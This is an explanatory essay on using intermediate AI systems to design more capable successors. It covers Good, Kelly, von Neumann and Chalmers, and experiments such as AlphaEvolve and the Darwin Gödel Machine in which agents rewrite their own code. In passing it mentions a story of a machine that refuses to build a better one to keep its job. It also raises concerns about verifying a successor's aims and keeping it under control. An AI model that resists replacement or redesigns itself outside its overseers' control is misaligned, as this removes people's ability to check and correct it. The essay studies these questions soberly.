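# Using intermediate and hybrid intelligences to design minds that people could not design alone

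## The proposal to use intermediate minds to design greater ones

An intermediate intelligence is a system that people build mainly to help them design a more capable system that they could not design unaided. The more capable system is its successor, and one full step from a system to its successor is a generation. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the idea in a short essay, *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), and repeated it almost word for word in his book *The Inevitable* (2016). He suggested that people might first have to build "intermediate intelligences" and then use their help to design "yet more rarefied intelligences" that people could not design alone.

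Kelly was speculating about a fairly distant possibility, but it has since become a practical matter for AI companies. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that abilities in programming, mathematics, research, tool use and coherent work over long periods now make it plausible for an AI system to design a better one. He writes that AI companies are beginning to pursue this, and that many of the people involved are asking whether anyone should start the process.

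### Why people might need such minds

Kelly starts from the claim that human thought is one of a great many kinds of thinking. In *Why we need to create AI that thinks* (2017), an excerpt from the book, he says that people call their own intelligence "general purpose" only because it solves more types of problem than the other minds they have met. He argues that every mind trades off strength in one dimension against strength in another, so human thinking may be weak on some questions. He suggests that quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter will "probably" require other intelligences as well as human intelligence. The harder questions that follow may require minds that are even more complex and more distant from human minds.

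Intermediate intelligences are used at this second stage. If the minds that could answer the hardest questions are very unlike human minds, people may not know how to design them and would first have to build minds within their reach that could help. In a talk transcribed by Singju Post, Kelly describes a shorter route, a "two-step program" in which people invent new kinds of thinking and then work alongside them on problems such as dark energy. People design the useful minds themselves in that program, while the book adds a step in which some of the invented minds help to design others.

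Kelly offers this tentatively, as a conjecture. He does not show that dark matter is beyond human thought, and physicists may just need more observations. In his argument, the new kinds of thinking need not be faster or deeper than human thinking, and he expects some of them to be simpler. So an intermediate intelligence could be worse than people at most things and still help design greater minds if it were good at some part of design that people do badly.

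The same view makes it unclear what "greater" means. In another 2017 essay, Kelly compares an intelligence to a symphony whose instruments differ in pitch, colour and tempo as well as loudness. If he is right, no single scale ranks all minds, and calling one mind greater than another means little without naming a task. For the proposal, the most important task is designing further minds.

### Five types of mind

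Kelly had been sorting minds by this ability for years before the book. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, on his blog The Technium, is a loose list of 29 possible minds, among them one that can create a greater mind and one that is self-aware but cannot. A second post, *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, turns those entries into a classification. The pages themselves show no date of posting, but the references in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) place the first in February 2007 and the second in September 2008, well before large language models. The second post distinguishes five types:

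1. a mind that can imagine, or at least identify, a greater mind;
2. a mind that can imagine a greater mind but cannot design one;
3. a mind that can design a greater mind;
4. a mind that can generate a greater mind, which creates a greater one in its turn, and so on;
5. a mind that cannot design a greater mind but can create a platform on which one emerges.

The types overlap, since anything of the second or third type also fits the first. People clearly fit the first, but Kelly says it is unclear whether they belong to the second or the third, and he ends the post without settling the question. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, also on The Technium, he warns against confusing the ability to imagine a greater mind with the ability to make one, especially since nobody has yet imagined such a mind in any detail. He also does not assume that a chain of the fourth type would continue forever,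 because the levels of intelligence may be like a ladder with uneven rungs.

The fifth type came out of Kelly's conversations with the historian of technology George Dyson. Their example was the web and Google, where they thought a rather dim intelligence was forming "without an overt top-down designer". Kelly adds that a chain of minds could change its method partway. A fourth or fifth generation that could not design the next might still build a system in which the next one emerged.

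The kind of intermediate intelligence people need depends on where they stand in this list. If they belong to the third type, they can design some greater minds directly and need help only with those further out of reach. If they belong to the second, they cannot design even the first greater mind, so their intermediate would have to be a narrow system that is no greater than they are overall, or arrive by the fifth route.

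### Good's argument from a machine already beyond people

The best-known argument about machines that design machines is half a century older than the book. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

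Good's definition assumes what Kelly wants to know how to get. In Kelly's terms, Good takes people to be minds of the third type and their first ultraintelligent machine to be of the fourth. If people are of the second type and have no indirect route, the explosion never starts. The definition also compares the machine only with people. It guarantees a better designer than any human being, but a further assumption is needed to conclude that the machine can improve on itself. Good did answer one objection at this point, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

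Good's earlier writings start with less capable machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, asks only for a machine that is "good enough" to be put to work on a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketches how this might happen. Engineers would begin with a machine that had the mental potential of a small lizard. For far more money they could build one with the potential of a human baby, and for slightly more again a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The baby Newton would thus be an intermediate intelligence, though Good does not use the term. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and he expected the best intellectual work until then to come from people and machines in close partnership.

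So the two men's views are closer than the 1965 definition suggests. They still differ on the first stage, which human designers would have to complete. Good saw it mainly as a problem of engineering and money, though he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which he thought unlikely. Kelly suspects that human designers might be unable to do it at all. In a note at the end of the 1962 essay, an editor raises a doubt relevant to both views, that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway.

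### Recursive self-improvement

Good's feedback process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, and those help build still better ones. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, gave the term a stricter sense in 2001 and 2007, in work on what he called "seed AI". In that sense, a change counts only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, rather than only its performance at some task.

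The "self" in "self-improvement" need not be a lone program that rewrites its own code, though many readers picture it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that the word is purely structural, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated scoring and computing hardware together. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the whole research and development system improves, and people may remain part of it.

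*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also gives a test for whether AI improvement has become self-reinforcing. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, and a growing share of AI work in a laboratory does not by itself show that they do. Suppose a model writes nearly all of a company's code, and the next model is better at translation but no better at research. The company has saved labour, but the new model's gains do not help it develop a better successor.

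Kelly's proposal requires less than recursive self-improvement. One intermediate intelligence that helped people design one successor would fulfil it, even if that successor could design nothing. Recursive self-improvement requires successors that can keep designing further successors, which is the difference between Kelly's third type and his fourth. Evidence that one step is possible is only weak evidence that the steps would continue.

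### What designing a mind means now

Good's argument and Kelly's five types do not describe what a designer does. That work is fairly well defined for today's leading AI systems, which grew out of large language models. A language model is a program that continues a text. *What is an LLM?* (2026), a talk for a lay audience, describes its workings as arithmetic on a very large scale. The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Making a language model involves four kinds of work.

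Engineers first design the model's architecture, including how many layers of calculation a text passes through, and write the software that runs it on thousands of chips. The weights start out random, so the model produces gibberish at first.

Pretraining comes next and uses an enormous amount of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The training program then computes an error, called the loss, which is −ln p if the model gave probability p to the word that did follow. For the passage "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The program works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this across trillions of words. The weights come to encode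 rules of grammar and the names of capitals, though nobody enters them, because encoding them improves the predictions.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a researcher, so developers train it further by reward. The model attempts a task many times, and an evaluator scores each attempt. The evaluator may be a set of tests for code, a program that checks the answer for mathematics, or a person or another model for conversation. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Good had expected something similar. The first machine he envisaged would contain a vast artificial neural network, and people would teach it much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement.

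In the last step, developers give the finished model tasks to test its abilities and check for dangerous behaviour. They then release it, train it further or abandon it.

Engineers choose the process that sets the model's weights, but they don't write the resulting mind at any stage. In a later post on The Technium, Kelly says this surprised the researchers themselves, who had only been extending patterns of language and had never tried to program thinking into their systems. His fifth type fits this work better than it fitted the web, because the code, data, reward and chips make up the platform and the model emerges on it.

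The comparison with Kelly's fifth type is imperfect because AI developers have far more control than anybody had over the web. They pick the data, define the reward and throw away results they dislike. "Emerges" is also a loaded word. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) separates emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which it ties to solving problems with increasing efficiency. A model may show abilities that nobody programmed and still fall short of that standard, so the comparison covers how such systems arise but leaves open how intelligent they are.

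If minds come about this way, the makers of a greater one may never need the knowledge that Kelly's third type implies. They need a process that yields better systems and some way to recognise a better system when it appears. An intermediate intelligence can help without understanding the whole design. It might write training code, propose an architecture, produce practice problems or score another model's attempts. *From AGI to ASI* sorts such contributions into three mechanisms: better code and designs, better data, and division of labour among many AI agents. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that the AI company Anthropic uses a scale for the growth of this help, which runs from people writing all the code to AI agents designing and training their own successors.

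### Can it be done, can it be checked, should it be done

Arguments about the proposal often conflate three questions. One is whether an intermediate system makes it possible to design a better successor, and whether that successor then does the same for the next. This question is about capability, and experiments and records of AI development can answer at least part of it.

A process that nobody fully understands can still produce a system that scores well, so whether anyone can check the result is a separate question. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such cases. Kelly touches on the difficulty when he mentions mathematicians' unease about proofs done by computer. Checks have to cover a successor's aims as well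 as its answers, because a company might establish that a new model is better at designing chips and still not know what the model would do with more freedom.

Whether people should do it depends on both of those answers and on other things. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he conceded that he was unsure whether its value would be positive or negative. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Conitzer argues that we still lack a clear framework for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. He also treats the decision to start as a game between two parties who face the same choice at the same time.

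## Whether a mind can make a mind greater than itself

In a lecture published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), the mathematician John von Neumann explained why it is easy to believe that nothing can make something greater than itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A therefore seems to contain everything in B and something more, so every machine should be simpler than its maker. By this reasoning, each intelligence in a chain of intermediate intelligences would be simpler than the one that made it.

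Von Neumann gave this argument to answer it. His answer comes below, after a later theorem that is a stronger version of the same intuition.

### The limit on what a program can produce

The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string of symbols x and then stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would let a much shorter program print them. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed constant (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

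Now suppose that a program reads some input and prints an output. Then

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the program or the input. To prove it, take the shortest description of the program and the shortest description of the input, and write one after the other. In front of them put a fixed routine that unpacks both and runs the program on the input. The result is itself a program that prints the output, so the shortest such program cannot be longer. The length of the fixed routine is c.

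Suppose a program writes a successor, which writes another, and so on, all sealed off from outside data and random numbers. Anyone could recreate the millionth program from the original program, the number one million and a routine that runs the chain that far. The number takes about 20 bits to write, plus a few to mark where it ends, so the millionth program can exceed the first in complexity by only a few dozen bits plus a constant for the routine. If a greater mind had to be much more complex in this sense, a sealed system could never produce one.

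### Why capability can grow anyway

Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard something is to describe, not what it can do. The million coin tosses are about as complex as a string of that length can be, and they are useless. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end, but the search would take far too long, so real chess programs rely on shortcuts. A designer who found better shortcuts would produce a much stronger player without adding anything that the short program did not already determine.

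The formula ignores running time, which Finzi and colleagues think is why it fits practice so badly. It implies that deterministic processing adds almost no information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, developers improve models with artificial data, and the game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules of its games. Finzi and colleagues therefore define "epiplexity" as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as distinct from whatever still looks random to that observer. A rough way to measure it is to train a model on the data, plot its loss during training, and take the area between that curve and the final loss. The area is small for pure noise, which contains nothing to learn, and for simple repetition, which the model learns at once.

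Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The rules produce objects that keep their shape and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could ignore these objects and simulate every cell. A limited observer does better to learn the kinds of object and how they behave, and so ends up with more structure than the rules contain. All real minds are limited in this way, so computing alone can give them something new. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity, their measure of the structure a limited observer can learn from data, does not guarantee that what a model has learned will help with any particular new task.

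The formula also has a term for input, which is enormous for AI systems. Developers feed a model trillions of words, along with test results and records of experiments. No laboratory works like the sealed box, and a designer that runs experiments can take in new information at every generation.

Even in the box, a search could turn up a very good design. A short program can list every possible design of a given length, even though most of those designs have no short description themselves. If a short test can pick out the best one, then that design must be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, however hard it was to find. Searching the whole list would take a long time, because there are more than 10³⁰ designs only 100 bits long. The theorem leaves a maker a great deal of room, but in practice the maker is limited by the data it can get, the time it has to search and the quality of its evaluator.

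### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

Von Neumann answered the intuition by describing a machine that builds another as complex as itself. He imagined it in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. It has three units:

- The constructor reads an instruction and builds whatever machine the instruction describes.
- The copier duplicates an instruction without carrying it out.
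- The controller first makes the constructor build the machine, then makes the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it.

If this machine is given an instruction that describes its own constructor, copier and controller, the constructor builds a second set of all three and the controller inserts a copy of the instruction. The new machine can then do everything the old one could. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, explains that this works because the machine uses the instruction twice, once as commands to follow and once as something to copy. Without the copier, the instruction would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

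The same scheme allows offspring to differ from their parents. Von Neumann added a description of another device, F, to the instruction, so that the machine would build F as well as reproduce. A random change in that part of the instruction replaces F with a different device, F′, which later generations inherit. If F′ can do more than F, the offspring is more capable than its parent. A change in the description of the three core units usually ends the line of descent.

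All of this is consistent with the theorem. Von Neumann pointed out that a larger product requires a larger instruction, so the extra complexity has to come from somewhere, and in this scheme it comes from random changes. One fixed constructor can build machines far more complicated than itself, so finding the right instruction is harder than construction. Von Neumann's machines don't find that instruction, but an intermediate intelligence would have to.

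Von Neumann concluded that there was probably a minimum level of complexity above which machines can reproduce themselves or make something more complicated. Machines below it can make only simpler machines, so their descendants degenerate. He admitted that nobody had defined "complication" properly, and later guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of elementary parts. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formalizes part of this idea mathematically. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, but that a threshold exists.

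Von Neumann's result shows that a product need not be simpler than its maker, but it doesn't establish how intelligent a mind must be to design a more intelligent one. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, so they exceed his minimum complexity, yet they design nothing.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers took up that problem directly. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human being, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. "AI++" stood for a machine at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

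1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers made every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters", such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, that stop people or machines from using the abilities they have. He allowed centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the other two.

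He gave two reasons to expect AI at all. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence with no foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Evolution is also the clearest counterexample to the idea that only a greater mind can make a lesser one, since evolution is not a mind. A sceptic can still argue that evolution needed a vast history, or a stroke of luck, that nobody could repeat.

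The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction does not, because although parents sometimes have a child cleverer than they are, they cannot improve the procedure to get a cleverer one still. Simulating a brain also fails to qualify, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Today's language models came from machine learning, so AI research has the kind of method the premise requires, though Chalmers's definition does not guarantee that the improvements will continue indefinitely.

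The amplification premise is Good's feedback loop. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that any system in the series can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and the series eventually reaches AI++. To ensure that the steps are large enough to reach AI++, δ can be a ratio, with AI++ set at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100.

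All this rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If the thesis holds, every later generation adds another 10%. If returns diminish, the gains might halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Intelligence if each gain is 10% | Intelligence if the gains halve |
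|---|---|---|
| 0 (the makers) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If each mind makes one 10% more intelligent than itself, the tenth generation is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original makers, and the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, no mind is ever more than about 1.21 times as intelligent as the makers, because the gains total only 20% before compounding. Every mind could therefore make a greater one without causing an intelligence explosion.

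Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted that they would prevail. He argued that fairly small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, whose work led to the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A single example is weak evidence about a long series of machines, especially since Turing could build on other people's logic and engineering. Chalmers also pointed out that the thesis need not hold for all minds or forever, only for one type of system over a limited number of generations.

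Chalmers added that the series does not have to start from a machine of human-level intelligence, a point that matters a good deal for Kelly's proposal. A system far less intelligent than people overall would do, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. He was unsure whether such a system could exist in practice, since the human mind was the clearest example he knew of a mind with this ability.

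### Uneven rungs and local peaks

In the argument so far, a mind that can take one step can also take the next. Kelly doubted this, so the ladder he described on The Technium has unevenly spaced rungs.

A series of minds, each designing the next, might advance several steps and then reach a mind that cannot design a better one. Suppose, for illustration, that every mind can design another up to 50% more intelligent than itself, but that workable minds exist only at intelligence levels 100, 140, 200, 290 and 450. The first three steps are increases of 40%, 43% and 45%, all within the limit. The last requires 55%, so the series stops at 290, even though design ability has grown in proportion to intelligence throughout.

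Kelly thought intelligence had many dimensions, so he preferred a second picture, the rugged landscape of evolutionary biology. Each hill is a different type of mind, and a mind's height on its hill shows how well it suits that type of thinking. A mind that improves by small steps climbs whatever hill it is on. At the top, every small change makes it worse, even if a much higher peak lies across the valley. A mind might thus become extremely powerful in one direction and be unable to change course, while a less perfect but nimbler mind could move on.

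Chalmers considered the same worry and gave two replies. The first was that intelligence has so many dimensions that there are probably many paths upward from any point. If a design can change in 20 independent ways, and each change is as likely to help as to harm, the chance that all 20 make it worse is about one in a million. But real changes are not independent, and the more they interact, the more rugged the landscape becomes. His second reply was that designers can see a promising region some way off and go straight to it instead of climbing step by step. He called this "hill-leaping", but it works only if the designer can see the region.

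An intermediate mind of a different kind can help here, because what counts as a small step depends on who is searching. In a design with 100 parts, there might be no single change that helps, but one pair of changes that helps a great deal. An engineer who tries one change at a time will conclude that the design can't be improved. A machine that tests all 4,950 pairs will find the improvement, and it need not be cleverer than the engineer in any ordinary sense. Kelly's intermediate intelligences would play this role on a larger scale, since a region of the landscape that people could reach only by a blind leap might be a small step away for a mind that thinks differently.

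An intermediate mind helps because it differs from human minds, so a more powerful mind of the human type might be stuck on the same peak as we are. A strange mind can also get stuck on a peak of its own, so a long series might need several kinds of intermediate. But Kelly conceded that we know nothing about the shape of this landscape, which could be smooth. His picture shows how a series of minds might fail, but gives no reason to think it will.

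### Whether "greater" needs a single scale

Kelly's view that no single scale ranks all minds is an objection to Chalmers. In his 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly rejected the idea of a ladder of intelligence and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compared this ladder to the old ladder of evolution, which had fish at the bottom and people at the top. Biologists now draw a disk with every living species on the rim, because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as people have. Minds are just as hard to rank. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus.

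If that is right, neither Chalmers's δ nor the numbers in the table measure anything. Chalmers himself saw part of this difficulty. He noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so anyone defending the argument has to show that the chosen scale captures something people care about.

He also offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a notion of intelligence or a single scale for minds. It starts with one ability, G, that can be compared between systems, such as programming. If people can create systems with more of G than they have, and systems with more of G are proportionately better at creating systems with G, then G will keep growing unless something prevents it. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in another ability that matters, H, such as some kind of scientific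 reasoning, then H will grow too.

Kelly's own examples support the reply, because he accepts that squirrels beat people at remembering acorns and that calculators beat them at arithmetic. If minds can differ in one ability, one of them can be better at designing minds. His objection still raises a doubt about whether better design ability would bring other abilities with it. Kelly thinks that every mind involves trade-offs, so each programmer in a series might be better than the last at programming but no better at physics or at judging what is worth doing. Chalmers accepted that the link between abilities was an open question, but thought that greater design ability was more likely to go with scientific ability than with happiness.

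Kelly also argued in the essay that intelligence must be finite because every known physical quantity is finite, and he asked why the maximum could not be us, or something only slightly beyond us. Chalmers had already answered that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit. A distant limit would not affect the proposal to use intermediate minds, which needs room for only a few generations above the human level at the tasks that matter. Machines already play chess and Go better than people do, so there is room above the human level in those games.

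### Whether AI systems can form new concepts

A more recent objection starts from the fact that current AI systems learn mostly from what people have written. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, lists an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles to superintelligence. The hypothesis, which comes from co-author Alexander Lerchner, is that such systems can absorb and recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones. An individual system would then level off near human ability, except in speed and memory, although large groups of systems might still go further.

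The report supports the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but the content is restricted to scientific knowledge from before Newton. The report calls it "highly improbable" that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. People reached general relativity over many generations by inventing concepts from observation and testing them against the world. A system that did the same would have to wait for experiments, so the pace of empirical science would limit its progress.

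This is an intuition about an experiment that nobody has run, and the comparison is a little unfair because no single person went from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. A fairer test would give a large group of models a long time, instruments and the freedom to experiment. Lerchner's deeper reason is also contestable. He holds that computation can't discover a new concept until an experiencing agent connects its symbols with physical reality. Chalmers deliberately judged intelligence by behaviour alone, and by that standard a system could count as having produced a new and useful concept whether or not it experienced anything.

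*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) offers some experimental support from computer vision. Two common types of image-recognition network learned to classify specially constructed images and did well while the images were small, but beyond a critical size their accuracy collapsed to about 50%, the level of guessing. The paper presents this as evidence for the barrier. The result does show that those networks had relied on memorising rather than on grasping what the images had in common, but it is weak evidence about language models that reason at length and get feedback from a proof checker.

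Mathematics offers a harder test, because in 2026 AI systems settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. In October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture more than 160 years old about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that any proof would require new concepts. The proof instead relied on hidden connections between existing ideas. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, some of whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

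The quasi-Riemann proof fits the abstraction barrier but also makes it less worrying. The system recombined human concepts, as the hypothesis predicts, but this took it much further than experts had thought possible. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes composing ideas from existing units from abstraction, which creates new units. The proof suggests that people are poor judges of when the existing units are no longer enough.

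On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that it consists of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed that the proof is correct. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable, and Alpöge estimated that a version in ordinary mathematical language would take 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof ought to give people insight and that this one gives none. The proof is hard to use as evidence about the abstraction barrier because nobody can yet say what ideas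 it contains. A Lean proof can define new objects wherever it needs them, so this one may contain a concept that mathematicians would recognise as new, or it may only rearrange old ones.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space, as in relativity or quantum theory. *From AGI to ASI* places most AI achievements so far on the lower two levels. The mathematical results show that systems that learn from human concepts can get beyond what people have achieved with those concepts, which rules out a strong version of the barrier. They don't rule out the narrower claim about discovering concepts in raw observations of the physical world, since a mathematical proof needs no observations.

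How much the narrower claim matters depends on what designing a better AI system requires. The same report attributes most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes. It contrasts these with rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An intermediate intelligence that could only recombine known techniques could still design a better successor through small changes. It might fail if the next system required an idea as new as the transformer was.

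## How an AI system does part of the design of its successor

Small changes to AI systems mostly come from trial and error, and AI systems can now do much of this searching themselves. The search is a loop:

1. Propose a change to the current design.
2. Build the changed version.
3. Run it on a set of tasks.
4. Score the results with an evaluator.
5. Keep the change or discard it.
6. Start again from a version that survived.

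Suppose a company wants to train a small language model faster. An AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, reads the training code and suggests doing part of the arithmetic with fewer digits. It edits the code, trains the model, and compares the training time and final loss with those of the old version. If training takes less time and the loss is no higher, the edit stays and the next proposal builds on it.

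Von Neumann's machines also passed on changes that happened to help, but those changes were random. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and research, so more of the changes it proposes are worth testing. It doesn't need to predict which ones will work, because the evaluator tests them.

### AlphaEvolve and the search for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs this loop on computer programs. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator that returns a score. DeepMind's Gemini language models propose edits, the evaluator runs each edited program, and a database stores the programs with their scores. Later proposals draw on several stored programs instead of only the best one, so the search can return to an approach that looked unpromising.

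Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. Applying his method within itself multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can check this method by writing out the algebra, which would reveal any error.

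*From AGI to ASI* cites this work along with improvements that AlphaEvolve made to chip circuits. In the more modest result that came closest to designing a successor, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to organise one calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a model had helped to make its own successors faster to train. But a 1% saving does not make the next model better at finding savings, and AlphaEvolve itself stayed as its engineers had written it.

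### Agents that rewrite their own code

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set a stricter standard, which they call recursive self-design. It has four conditions:

- There is a target AI system whose code, tools, instructions or memory can be inspected and changed.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes. Random changes and patches written by people do not count.
- Tests on an outside task influence which changed versions survive.
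- The surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

A system can satisfy all four conditions without changing the weights of its language model. Much of what an agent can do depends on its harness, the code around the model that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. AlphaEvolve easily meets the conditions on proposals and testing, but it usually works on other programs, so it does not change itself.

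The closest match Li and colleagues found is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). Its name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead.

The program begins with a single coding agent that has a command line, a file editor and a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting agent, called a child, then attempts a set of programming tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent.

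After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from changes that would be familiar to programmers. The later agents read only the relevant lines of a file, replaced short passages instead of whole files, tried again when a fix was empty, and wrote several fixes to choose from. Two agents in the archive both tried to make editing more precise, but differences in the details led one to score 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

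When the system's developers removed the archive, it reached only 23% on SWE-bench. This fits Kelly's picture of a rugged landscape, because an archive lets the search leave a local peak and start again from a lower point elsewhere. When they instead had a fixed agent do all the redesigning, the score reached 39%, 11 points below the full system. That gap suggests that improved agents were also better at redesigning agents, though it could come from other things that varied over a full run.

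The gains carried over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, while the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. People set the outer loop, including the archive, the tests and the rule for picking parents, and it stayed the same throughout.

### A stronger system from 2026

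*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI for improving an agent that does AI research. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives some code, a way to measure its performance and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to improve the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and gives the new version the same tasks and budget.

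The research agent sees only a public score while it works. The outer loop grades it on private data, using the average score over T tasks:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where a is the research agent and r₁ is the private score of the solution it hands in for task 1, and so on. A rewrite survives only if its grade beats the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade has to come from better use of the money.

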